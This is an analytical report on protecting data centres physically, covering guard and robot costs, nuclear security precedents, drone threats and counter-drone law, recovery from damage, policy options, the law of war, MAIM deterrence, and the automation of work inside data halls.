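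Novva, a data centre company, uses Spot robots on its 100-acre campus in West Jordan, Utah. Utah Business' *This robot dog can patrol your data center* reports that the robots, which Novva adapted with engineers at Brigham Young University, check the temperature of machines and monitor access to buildings. Frayne told Business Insider that data centre customers also want robots for industrial inspection, mapping and monitoring construction. These jobs may justify the price better than security does, since a large site probably has many more leaks and overheating machines than intruders.

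A patrol robot can find an open door and send a picture of anyone standing beside it, but it can't search a bag, calm an angry contractor or hold an intruder until the police come. Entrepreneur credits the robots with scaring off intruders, but deterrence is as hard to measure for a robot as for a fence. A robot connected to the site's network also needs protection from hackers.

Drones are better suited to very large sites. A drone can cross a 1,000-acre campus in a couple of minutes and show the control room what triggered an alarm before a guard has started driving. The control room can then assess the alarm faster, but the guard's journey takes just as long. Wind, batteries and aviation rules keep drones on the ground some of the time, so a site should not rely on one to meet its response time.

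### How nuclear plants pay for armed guards

The nuclear industry has spent much longer trying to reduce the cost of guards. *Security Regulations Pose Economic Challenge for SMRs*, from the US think tank American Action Forum, describes a plant with at least 26 security staff on site at all times, ten of them armed responders, plus a supervising director. It estimates annual costs of $7.4 million for staff and $2.7 million for paperwork, or $10.1 million in total, excluding maintenance and upgrades. This estimate is older and uses average wages. At Paragon's Guard II rate, 26 posts would cost $14.4 million a year.

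The fixed size of the guard force is a particular problem for small modular reactors (SMRs), which produce much less electricity than ordinary ones. A cost of $10.1 million is about $10,000 per megawatt for a 1,000-megawatt plant and $100,000 per megawatt for a 100-megawatt plant. Small data centres face the same problem.

Designers of small reactors hope to solve this problem in two ways. They can put vital equipment behind thick walls or below ground, with few entrances, so that intruders take longer to reach it. They can also use built-in safety features, such as cooling that works without pumps or outside power, so that intruders have fewer ways to cause a release of radiation and need longer to do it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors* (2024) proposed rules that would judge such designs by how well their protection performs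 and reduce the need for case-by-case exemptions.

Barriers can also be a good investment for data centres. Removing one guard post that costs $350,400 a year for 15 years is worth about $3.2 million today at a discount rate of 7%. An operator would save money by spending less than that on walls, doors and sensors, provided that these make the post unnecessary.

Even with barriers, a site still needs responders. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories modelled a hypothetical small reactor that relied on responders arriving from elsewhere. They expected this to require fewer people than an on-site force, but it required more, because the attackers could take up strong positions inside and fight off the responders as they arrived. Sandia's *Security by Design Light Water Small Modular Reactor* (2026) therefore studied an on-site force for the same plant, using computer modelling and a two-day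 tabletop exercise, aiming to show that such a force could be effective and affordable.

The result matters for any data centre that plans to rely on the police against an armed group. Even if the walls hold until the police arrive, the police may need many more people than guards already in position would. The finding is less worrying for most sites, where the expected intruder is a lone thief, who is unlikely to defend a data hall.

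The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published in June, proposes a much broader change, replacing many detailed security rules for reactors with performance standards. The commission estimates that the changes would save it and the industry $45–52 million a year. The savings can't all come from guards, because the proposal also changes rules on drug testing, spent fuel storage and reporting.

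Critics think the proposal goes much too far. It would let owners dismiss their armed response forces and rely solely on local police, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear security, so this is an opponent's reading. If it is right, Sandia's result is a strong argument against the change. The group's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* reports that regulators had staged mock attacks at 57 plants by 1998, and that guards at 27 failed to stop the attackers even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Nuclear guards do much better in today's exercises, so an armed force evidently needs more than weapons and numbers.

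Data centres can borrow the nuclear industry's barriers more easily than its built-in safety. The rules on reactor sabotage are mainly meant to prevent a release of radiation. If an attacker wrecks the equipment that sends electricity to the grid, the owner may lose months of revenue without any danger to the public. For a data centre's owner, that kind of outage is the main harm from sabotage. The nearest equivalents to built-in safety are spare cooling and power equipment in separate places, and another site that can take over the work, but these are expensive for an AI campus. Encryption is a cheaper equivalent against theft, because it can make a stolen storage drive useless to the thief.

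### Which posts an operator can remove

Machines can take over most of the watching, patrolling and record-keeping. Badge readers already record who opened a door and when, more consistently than a guard with a clipboard. Guards can lose concentration during a night shift, a problem fixed sensors don't have. People are still better at judging ambiguous alarms, searching bags and dealing with someone who refuses to leave, and only a response force can stop a determined intruder. Scanners could still help a lot with searches, because guards have performed poorly in covert tests.

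Operators can easily overlook this last function because the same guards often watch and respond. Suppose that four of the 20 posts on the gigawatt campus are for dedicated responders and six are for patrols that join them in an emergency. Replacing the patrols with robots and cameras saves $2.1 million a year in guard costs but cuts the response force from ten to four. In Snell's teaching table, that lowers the chance of defeating seven attackers from 0.9 to 0.06. Four may be plenty against a single trespasser. Before removing any posts, the operator has to decide which of these attackers the site should be able to stop. Dunton describes operators moving guards from static posts to more valuable work, which can strengthen the response force.

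The savings from cutting guards are certain and appear in this year's accounts, while the extra risk may not show for decades. If the guards eliminated a 1 in 600 yearly chance of a six-month shutdown, they would be worth about what they cost. Even then, a manager who removed all of them would have a 98% chance of seeing no such shutdown in ten years, so the decision would probably look prudent.

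In a shared data centre, the landlord often pays for the guards, while the tenants own the servers and lose the use of them in an outage. The landlord may owe some compensation, but it will rarely cover everything an idle AI cluster could have earned. Tenants who want better protection can specify the number of responders and their maximum response time in the lease, and reserve the right to test both without notice.

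## Who protects a data centre against drones and hostile states?

A lease can specify how many responders a site has and how quickly they must arrive, but responders can do little about a drone. Detecting an intruder in time to respond depends on barriers that slow the intruder after the alarm, and fences don't slow a drone. If radar detects a drone five kilometres away and it flies at 180 kilometres an hour, the site has 100 seconds before it arrives. Staff can reach a shelter in that time, but there is nobody for the responders to intercept.

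Data centre standards mostly do not cover attacks by drones or hostile states. Most concentrate on restricting physical access, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Scientific American (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Since the strikes on Amazon in March 2026, data centres have also been attacked in the war in Ukraine. A Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data centre belonging to the hosting company MiroHost on 23 September. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres run by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Mint's *Decoded* reports that the strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation, and that the buildings housed three supercomputers with American chips, which Russia has had trouble buying since 2022.

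### Detection, shields and distance

Detection is the one measure that nearly every operator can use. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can help to spot a drone, though Stokel-Walker notes that some newer drones give off no control signal for radio sensors to pick up. John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost says in Network World's *War in Middle East raises concerns about physical data center security* (2026) that all an operator can do is detect the drone and call the local emergency services. That may be enough if the drone is only taking photographs, but if it is armed, the warning mainly saves lives. MiroHost's staff were in a shelter elsewhere when the building was hit.

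Shielding can limit the damage. Peter Judge of Uptime Institute suggests screens around generators and ventilation units, and nets or screens overhead to obstruct the view from the air, but he gives no prices. Screens protect better against fragments from a near miss than against a direct hit. Operators can't seal cooling equipment in concrete because it needs a free flow of air.

Spacing equipment out keeps one explosion or fire from destroying both a unit and its backup. Suppose a site needs ten transformers and has twelve. If they stand in a row and a fire destroys three adjacent ones, nine remain and the site loses a tenth of its power. If they stand in six well-separated pairs and a fire destroys one pair, ten remain and the site still runs at full capacity. The operator has to pay for extra land and cable, and both are much easier to arrange before construction than after.

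Some companies have built data centres underground. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, reports an estimate of more than $2,000 per square foot for a hardened bunker in the United States, about twice the cost of building on the surface. At that rate, a campus of two million square feet would cost an extra $2 billion, or about 5% of Epoch AI's $44 billion estimate for a gigawatt site. The estimate comes from the owner of a company that sells bunkers, and his clients mostly want much smaller spaces, so it may not hold for a large campus. He also expects construction to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. An AI company racing its competitors would probably mind the delay more than the money. A bunker still needs power from the grid and somewhere to release its heat.

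Only armed forces can try to shoot down the drones in a large attack, and even good air defences let some through. The strikes on Amazon's data centres happened in countries with modern air defences. If defences stop each drone with probability 0.9, independently, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 20 drones it is 88%. Raising the probability to 0.99 cuts the figure for 20 drones to 18%, but a government must also defend airports, power stations and its own bases.

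Network World rates the chance of a drone attack on a US data centre as extremely low. Bekisz worries more about insiders and vehicles. Those priorities seem right for an operator in Ohio, but not for one in Abu Dhabi.

### Who may jam or shoot down a drone?

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a data centre operator that shoots one down may commit a federal crime. Communications law also bans jammers, which drown out a drone's radio signals and can disrupt other users nearby. In 2020, federal agencies warned companies that even detection equipment could break wiretapping laws if it reads the signals between a drone and its pilot. Radar and cameras raise fewer legal problems.

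Congress has given the departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security limited powers to stop drones that threaten particular sites and events. The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence law that President Trump signed in December 2025, extended such powers to state and local police and prison authorities whose officers have completed federal training, but not to private guards.

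The change helps a data centre only if trained officers and their equipment are already close by, because an officer who sets off when the operator calls will not arrive within 100 seconds. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion article by a former police officer, argues that police chiefs should help plan the emergency response for a new data centre before it opens, with support from the industry. This is reasonable, since without that support a small police department may have to pay to protect a site whose customers are thousands of miles away.

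In Britain, the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes deliberate interference with radio signals an offence, and shooting at a drone could break aviation and firearms law. Police can obtain authorisation to act against drones, but a data centre's owner can't. In October 2025 the defence secretary announced plans to let the armed forces shoot down drones near military bases. The plans would not cover commercial data centres. Germany's cabinet approved a bill that month to give the federal police similar powers.

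These restrictions are reasonable because a falling drone can injure someone, and a guard who has to decide in seconds may mistake a surveyor's drone for an attacker's. Letting the police place counter-drone equipment at a few of the most important sites seems safer than letting every operator buy a jammer.

### How long would a damaged site be out of action?

Gladstone AI, an American company that advises the government on AI risks, wrote the redacted report that TIME described. The company claimed in 2025 that a cheap attack could stop a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Recovery times after real fires and attacks offer a test of that estimate.

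| Event | Damage | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf substation, California, 2013 | 17 transformers | 27 days for repairs, without a major blackout |
| Pangyo data centre, South Korea, 2022 | Battery fire | More than five days for the internet company Kakao |
| Daejeon government data centre, South Korea, 2025 | Battery fire that put 709 government systems out of service | About three months for the last systems |
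| Amazon data centres, Gulf, 2026 | Drone strikes | Unfinished after almost eight months |

The table supports Gladstone's claim only in part. A well-prepared owner can recover from serious damage in weeks, even without a second site. The Gulf case shows that an outage of more than six months is possible, but it followed attacks by a state during a war that flared up again in July. Amazon may also have had little reason to hurry repairs that Iran might undo.

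The long wait for transformers is the strongest support for Gladstone's estimate. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a new power transformer in the United States at about 128 weeks in mid-2025, or nearly two and a half years. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from a US foreign policy think tank, points out that the armed forces rely on the same commercial power equipment and servers as industry, so a shortage of transformer steel or copper delays both. Waits could therefore lengthen in a war, when more sites would need replacements.

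But a site is out of action only until its owner can work around the damage. PG&E repaired its 17 damaged transformers at Metcalf, so it didn't have to wait for new ones. When a transformer fire at a substation closed Heathrow Airport in March 2025, flights resumed within a day because the airport could draw power from other substations. A data centre could borrow a transformer, run on generators or restart at partial capacity. If it loses one of ten transformers, it may lose a tenth of its computing, or none if it has a spare.

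A spare transformer is good value for an AI campus. Suppose one costs $10 million, an illustrative figure, and lasts 20 years. At a discount rate of 7%, that is about $940,000 a year. If the transformer it replaces supplies 100 megawatts and the site would otherwise wait 128 weeks for a new one, the idle capacity would cost about $2.1 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million per megawatt a year. The spare would then pay for itself even if the yearly chance of needing it were only 1 in 2,200. Surveys by CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, have put the rate of major failures in large transformers far higher, at somewhat under 1% a year. A spare is therefore worth buying even without counting the risk of sabotage. The operator should check that it fits the site and store it well away from the working units.

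Spares can't help if the servers burn, and lost data may then be a bigger problem than lost hardware. According to War on the Rocks, the 2021 fire at OVHcloud's campus in Strasbourg knocked out about 3.6 million websites, many of which could be restored only if their owners had copies elsewhere. The same was true of Amazon's customers in the Gulf.

The most encouraging case is MiroHost, which had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia before the attack. Only about one in 20 of its customers suffered disruption when it lost the building in Kyiv. Such dispersal protects against almost any attack on a single site, including kinds that nobody has thought of. But an operator that waits for an attack before looking for capacity may not find any. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) puts the share of American data centre space still available at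 1%. MiroHost's solution would also be far too expensive for most long AI training runs.

Gladstone's estimate of six months to a year is therefore plausible for a site that loses several hard-to-replace parts and has no spares, but treating it as the normal result of a cheap attack would be a mistake. Operators could settle much of the argument by listing every part whose loss would stop the site, how long each takes to replace, and where the nearest spare is.

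### Should data centres be a separate critical-infrastructure sector?

The US government recognises 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, such as energy, water and communications. Each has a lead agency that studies the risks and helps companies manage them. Data centres fall partly under information technology and partly under communications. Andy Ogles, chairman of a House Homeland Security subcommittee, complained at its hearing on 29 April 2026 that the current system does not make clear which agency would lead the response to an attack on a data centre.

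CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports that three of the four witnesses favoured treating data centres separately in some way. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, an industry group, saw a benefit in a coordinating council for data centres. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, suggested a single sector for data centres and cloud companies, because the same firms own much of both. Samuel Visner, who chairs an organisation that shares information about threats to space systems, agreed. Scott Algeier, who runs a similar organisation for the IT industry, took no position. MeriTalk reports that all four agreed with copying Britain's approach. But both outlets quote Algeier as saying that data centres are already part of discussions on critical infrastructure, which sounds more like satisfaction with the present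 system.

Montgomery's written testimony was more cautious than his answer at the hearing. In it, he asked Congress to make the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads on both relevant sectors, explain where data centres fit. He formally requested only one new sector, a 17th, for space systems. The American Security Project wants the 17th sector to cover AI data centres, but only the largest and most strategic ones.

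A new sector would create a lead agency, a forum for sharing warnings and a basis for minimum standards, but it would not physically protect equipment such as generators. The American Security Project also wants the sector to report incidents under a 2022 law, but that law covers cyber incidents, so physical intrusions would still go unreported unless Congress or a regulator added them. Bekisz told Network World that operators have kept some break-ins out of the media.

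CISA is also poorly equipped to take on more work. Montgomery cites the agency's own finding that 40% of posts in key areas were vacant, and a White House proposal to cut its budget by another $707 million. A working team inside an existing sector would probably do more good than a 17th sector with no staff.

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation gives operators closer contact with government security experts and a clearer claim to help in an emergency, but does not by itself require them to do anything. A cybersecurity bill introduced in November 2025 would impose duties on larger data centres, mainly for their networks and systems. A designation that covers only the building would leave out the infrastructure it relies on. Barnett and Wilson warn that a well-protected site may still depend on a substation or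 fibre route several miles away with much weaker protection.

### Standards, intelligence and insurance

In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance for AI data centres, SP 800-239, and took comments until 25 September. Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, describes it as voluntary guidance on securing the computers that train and run AI models. It covers insiders, tampered software and hardware, and the links between data centres that train a model together. The draft leaves the perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, and staff to a related initiative, so an operator could follow all of it and be no better protected against drones.

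Parts of the draft still apply to recovery. Software that routes work around broken hardware and restarts from saved copies is as useful after an attack as after an ordinary fault, provided some hardware still works.

Before NIST's draft appeared, IAPS had asked for an AI data centre standard that would start with current best practice and later rise to a level that could resist leading states. It also wants government money for research, a system for companies and governments to share reports of incidents and near misses, and less reliance on Chinese components. IAPS argues that companies will spend too little on preventing breaches because some of the harm falls on competitors and national security. The same argument applies to outages, since Amazon's own losses in the Gulf didn't include the inconvenience to people who couldn't use their banks or taxi apps. However, most of IAPS's measures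 deal with spying and tampering and would do little against an attack from the air.

In *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, published in March 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, Emily Harding notes that technology companies have security staff but no air defences. She proposes that the United States declare that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the country, without naming the companies. She also wants intelligence to be shared faster and the government to act as backup insurer if commercial policies exclude acts of war. In November, Rajic (2026), in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, renewed the think tank's call for policymakers to consider the physical protection of data centres.

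Sharing intelligence is the easiest of Harding's proposals to defend. It costs little, and a few hours' notice would let a company move data and evacuate staff. The declaration is harder to assess. Iran hit Amazon while American aircraft were already bombing Iran, so a threat of retaliation could have added little deterrence. It might work better in peacetime, but the government would then have to carry out the threat if a building in another country were attacked. As the American Security Project points out, no legal framework defines what the United States owes to privately owned American data centres abroad.

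Government insurance could keep companies operating in dangerous places. The main objection is that companies have less reason to avoid a risk they don't pay for. Congress could reduce this problem by insuring only sites with copies of their data elsewhere, adequate spares and a tested recovery plan.

A stricter option would be to guard the largest AI sites about as heavily as nuclear plants. The 26 guard posts in the nuclear example would cost $14.4 million a year at Paragon's prices, about as much as 15 idle hours would cost a gigawatt site. The guards could help a great deal against an armed group on the ground. But US regulations expressly do not require nuclear plants to defend against attacks by foreign enemies of the United States, because that is the government's job. Copying nuclear rules would therefore not settle who defends AI sites against hostile states.

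### Who pays, and what gets delayed?

The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs to spend an extra $2 billion on the physical and cyber defences of AI data centres by 2030, much less than the extra $500 billion the group wants for computing power. The estimate relies on a commercial guide to data centre costs, so it is a rough guess and could easily be too low. Putting a single large campus underground might also cost $2 billion.

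Delay may be a more serious objection to dispersal than cost. The American Security Project reports that in May 2026 an estimated 60% of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled, with power the main constraint. Dispersal makes this worse because every reserve site needs its own grid connection. In *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) argue that governments should prioritise spreading data centres out. This looks feasible for banks, hospitals and government services, which need modest amounts of computing, but for AI training, building a reserve site competes directly with building the first one.

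Companies can also reasonably complain about duplicated rules. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), from an American law firm, lists reviews of foreign investment, restrictions on sensitive data and export controls among the federal requirements already facing data centre developers. Operators with government, health or financial customers have further rules. Wiley warns that voluntary NIST guidance often later appears in government contracts. But New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from another think tank, finds that AI data centres have mostly had no dedicated security effort. Both can be true, because most existing rules concern data and ownership, and few cover what happens when a building burns. A short physical security standard that accepts evidence from existing audits would add less paperwork than another complete set of controls.

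The fairest way to divide the costs is by who can provide each protection. Operators can pay for spares, spacing, shields and detection, and pass the cost on to customers. Customers can pay for copies of their data. Governments have to provide air defence and intelligence, which taxpayers already fund. The cost of local policing is harder to assign because the town pays while the benefits go elsewhere. A payment from the operator, agreed before planning permission, would solve most of this problem.

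### When is a data centre a lawful target?

The law of war forbids attacks on civilian objects. The usual definition of a military objective comes from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely regard the core of this definition as binding on all states.

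A data centre that runs an army's targeting software can meet both conditions, even if a private company owns it and most of its customers are civilians. One that holds only bank accounts and shopping records normally can't. The attacker has to consider what the particular data centre does, because a company's military contract does not turn all of its buildings into targets. FPRI argues that the boundary between civilian computing and military command has effectively vanished, since the Pentagon uses commercial cloud companies. This is a fair description of the industry, but it doesn't settle whether a particular data centre is a lawful target.

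Cloud computing makes both conditions harder to apply. Military work may move between sites within minutes, so an attacker may not know where it is running. If the work would continue elsewhere, destroying the building may bring no definite advantage. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target before attacking. Iran's reported reason for the strike in Bahrain, to learn what such centres did for enemy forces, is a poor legal defence because Iran had to establish that before it attacked.

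Another target from the same war is harder to classify as military or civilian. On 11 March, according to CSIS, a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah and disrupted the pay of Iran's armed forces. It also knocked out the bank's online services, at least temporarily. Armed forces need to be paid, but paying them contributes less directly to combat than guiding a missile does. The United States has traditionally been more willing than many other countries to treat economic assets that sustain a war effort as lawful targets.

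Under the rule of proportionality, an attacker must not strike even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property count as harm. Lawyers disagree about whether the loss of data or of a banking service also counts, which leaves a large gap in the protection of a building that stores other people's records. States must also, as far as feasible, avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas. A government that moves military computing into an ordinary city data centre increases the danger to everyone nearby.

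Harding doubts that states such as Iran or Russia will pay much attention to these rules. On 11 March, an Iranian outlet published a list of 29 "tech targets" belonging to American companies. The rules may still influence countries that care about their allies' opinion. An operator can't rely on the rules for protection, but it can avoid weakening its case by keeping military and civilian work in separate buildings.

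### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, threatens every other state, because it could either succeed and dominate them or lose control of the system. Rivals therefore have strong reasons to sabotage the project before it is finished, by means ranging from covert cyber operations to attacks on data centres.

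If every major power knows this, none can expect to win by racing, and each may hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side starts a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. Unlike nuclear deterrence, in which states threaten to retaliate for an attack, MAIM involves threatening to stop a project that may not have harmed anyone yet. They think roughly this situation already exists and want to make it more stable. They propose that states make clear how they would escalate, allow some inspection of one another's projects, and build large AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

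Whether the argument works depends partly on what rivals can see. Satellite images show big campuses, but not whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A breakthrough in software might leave no outward sign. A state could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. There is also no agreed point at which a project becomes intolerable. Models improve in small steps, so a government that intends to strike at the last moment may not recognise when that moment has come.

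Researchers at RAND, including Michael Mazarr, questioned the analogy with nuclear deterrence soon after the paper appeared. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war that MAIM is supposed to prevent. The victim might also resume the work elsewhere from saved copies of the model, in which case sabotage would only delay it. Defenders of MAIM reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty, since a company may hesitate to spend $40 billion on a campus if there is even a modest chance of losing it. They also argue that an open race or one country's monopoly could be more dangerous than MAIM.

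The 2026 strikes are weak evidence for or against the theory, which is that the threat of attack can deter superintelligence projects in peacetime without anyone carrying it out. The strikes show that states will attack data centres, but Iran and Ukraine did so in wars already under way, and there is no sign that either was trying to stop a superintelligence project.

Shields, spares, bunkers and dispersal all make sabotage less effective, but under MAIM they could also provoke an attack. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, making a leading AI project almost impossible to sabotage could persuade a rival to attack before the protection is complete. A bunker that takes more than three years to build would give the rival plenty of time. Governments therefore have a reason to discuss inspection before they harden their most advanced sites. The argument against hardening is much weaker for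 a hospital's records or a bank's servers, because no rival needs to be able to destroy those to feel safe.

The advice to build away from cities is easier to accept, even for people who reject the rest of the theory. It puts fewer civilians at risk, and long training runs can tolerate a remote location better than services that must respond to users instantly. But a remote site may be much further from police, fire crews and repair engineers, so the operator will need more of its own responders and spare parts on site.

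## How much of the work inside a data centre can be done without people?

Technicians are probably harder to recruit far from cities, which is one reason for operators that build there to automate more of the work. Large data centres already employ few people for their size. According to JLARC, the auditor of Virginia's legislature, industry representatives say a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. George Mason University (2026) repeats the figure and calls such a building "deliberately low-labor". If all 50 worked 40-hour weeks spread evenly around the clock, about a dozen would be inside at any moment.

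Figures for bigger sites vary a lot, and most are promises. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, found one figure in company records, for a Vantage data centre outside Reno. Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* gives the expected workforces of two very large projects. In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, Pitcock (2026), a senior vice president at Oracle, makes a broader claim about the company's AI sites.

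| Site | Permanent staff | Basis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vantage, near Reno, 1.1 million square feet | 73 | Business records, 2024 | Latitude Media |
| Meta, Lebanon, Indiana, $10 billion | About 300 | Plan | Latitude Media |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana, $50 billion | 1,000 | Plan | Information Age |
| Oracle AI site | Typically over 1,000 | Company claim | Pitcock |
| Western Downs, Queensland | 1,400 | Developers' claim | Information Age |

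The Reno figure may be low because Vantage leases space to other companies and might not count their technicians. The Oracle and Queensland figures may be high, since companies that want local support have a reason to promise jobs. Lightcast's *Data Centers and the Local Workforce* (2026), which draws on several economic reports, gives a range of 50 to 400 permanent staff per site.

Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Jobs* (2026) estimates staff per megawatt. Virginia's main utility connected 1,910 megawatts of data centres in 2023 and 2024, while the state's data-processing industry added 2,148 jobs, or about 1.1 per megawatt. The industry category includes firms that don't run data centres, which pushes the figure up, but it probably leaves out guards and cleaners who work for contractors. At this rate a gigawatt campus would employ about 1,100 people. Food & Water Watch's figure is similar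 to Oracle's, which is some reassurance because the group wants a moratorium on new data centres and Oracle wants to build more.

Technicians replace failed drives, memory and network parts, swap cables, and restart servers that have stopped responding. Facilities engineers inspect pumps, chillers, batteries and generators, and repair them when they leak or wear out. Logistics staff receive deliveries and track spare parts. In an emergency, someone may have to isolate a burst coolant pipe, operate a switch by hand or let firefighters in.

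Installing and removing racks is also steady work. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that operators keep servers for about 41 months on average. An AI campus with 7,000 racks that kept them for that long would have to replace five or six every day.

### Why operators want fewer people

Many operators struggle to find skilled staff. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 53% had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier, and 28% had lost staff to competitors. Lightcast counted 27,650 job advertisements for data centre technicians and engineers in the six months to February 2026, up 23% on the previous six months.

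Operators also hope to reduce mistakes. Among those who had suffered an outage serious enough to report, 89% told Uptime that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. These problems go well beyond a technician pulling out the wrong cable, and a machine that follows a bad procedure can still cause an outage. Operators seem to have noticed this, as only 40% now expect AI to lower the risk of human error, down 11 percentage points from 2025.

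AI data halls are becoming unpleasant places to work. Forrester's *Robotics In Data Centers* mentions noise, extreme temperatures and exposure to cooling fluids. Noelle Walsh, who runs Microsoft's data centre operations, said the weight of new servers was the company's main reason for looking at robots. An operator with no staff to keep comfortable could also run the halls hotter, up to the chips' limit, and spend less on cooling.

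Saving on wages is a weaker reason to automate than it might seem. A thousand employees at an illustrative $100,000 each cost $100 million a year, about 1.2% of Epoch AI's estimate of the annual cost of running a gigawatt site. Faster repairs could be worth nearly as much. Microsoft Research, which is developing repair robots, says technicians can take many hours or days to service failed hardware. If robots kept 1% more of the campus running, the extra computing would be worth about $85 million a year.

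Security is rarely the main reason for automating work in a data centre. Donnellan and colleagues report results for eight benefits of AI, none of which concerns security, and Forrester mentions security as one job for robots, alongside cable management and drive replacement. The argument that having fewer people improves security comes mostly from researchers worried about the theft of AI models, including some of the experts RAND interviewed. Even they were mainly concerned with who can access the model weights, rather than with everyone who enters the building.

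### Project Natick

Microsoft ran the best-known test of servers operating without human access. In spring 2018 it lowered a sealed steel vessel the size of a shipping container 117 feet to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland. Engineers had filled the vessel with dry nitrogen, and seawater cooled the servers. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that 855 servers ran unattended for 25 months and eight days, while 135 others ran in an ordinary data centre for comparison. Microsoft puts the number of servers in the vessel at 864.

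Microsoft's *Project Natick* reports that servers under water failed one-eighth as often as servers on land. Six of the 855 underwater servers failed (0.7%), compared with eight of the 135 on land (5.9%). If both groups had the same underlying failure rate, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. But with only 14 failures, the land rate could plausibly be anything from three to 24 times the underwater rate.

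The team's main explanations were that nitrogen corrodes components less than oxygen does, and that nobody was there to bump into anything. Microsoft also pointed to the steady temperature of the sea. The experiment can't separate these causes because the land servers differed in all three respects. If nitrogen accounted for most of the improvement, keeping people out of an ordinary data hall would achieve much less than Natick did. This could be tested by running otherwise identical, unstaffed halls on land, some filled with nitrogen and some with air.

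Microsoft's idea for a lights-out facility, one designed to run with nobody routinely inside, was to leave the few failed servers switched off and replace everything about every five years. Over that time, an operator would lose 1.7% of its servers at Natick's failure rate and about 13.5% at the rate on land. On a campus with $30 billion of computing hardware, this would leave about $500 million of equipment idle in the first case and about $4 billion in the second.

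AI hardware would probably do worse than either. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, most of them due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. With eight chips to a server, that is about 1.4 interruptions per server a year. Many did not need a physical repair, but an operator that abandoned every server with a fault would soon run short of servers.

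Microsoft no longer has any data centres under water. Walsh told DCD that the experiment "worked" and the company would apply the lessons elsewhere. Windows Central's *Microsoft waves goodbye to underwater data centers* (2024) notes that Microsoft said little about why it stopped. ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* suggests that servicing was the problem, which is plausible because raising the vessel took a full day and required unusually calm seas. Chinese companies have continued similar projects off Hainan.

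### Robots in the data hall

Robots on land have a harder job, because they have to repair equipment built for human hands. Meta's tests are the best documented, because WIRED interviewed current and former employees in 2026. Most other coverage repeats WIRED's reporting and so doesn't independently confirm it.

TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) describes the three main trials. Meta has been testing two robots from Watney Robotics at Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Each has two arms, and their task is to swap network cables. Meta is also testing a Kinova arm that turns servers off and on. In New Albany, Ohio, machines from ABB reseat components, pulling them out and pushing them back in to restore a bad connection. According to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, Meta has also deployed a much simpler, finger-like robot that presses the power button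 on hardware such as Mac minis.

The Watney robots work under supervision and are slower than technicians. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. This is a serious limitation because companies are spending the most on installing AI racks of this kind. Helen Oleynikova, who runs another robotics company, told WIRED there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

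One Meta employee thought a successful cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80% of the workload in some jobs. Some headlines turned this into a claim that robots could replace 80% of the work, but as tbreak points out, the figure is not a forecast by Meta. *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (Sheera, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesman as saying the company needs "more workers, not fewer". The employee and the spokesman could both be right for a while, since a company that is building very quickly can automate part of each job and still hire.

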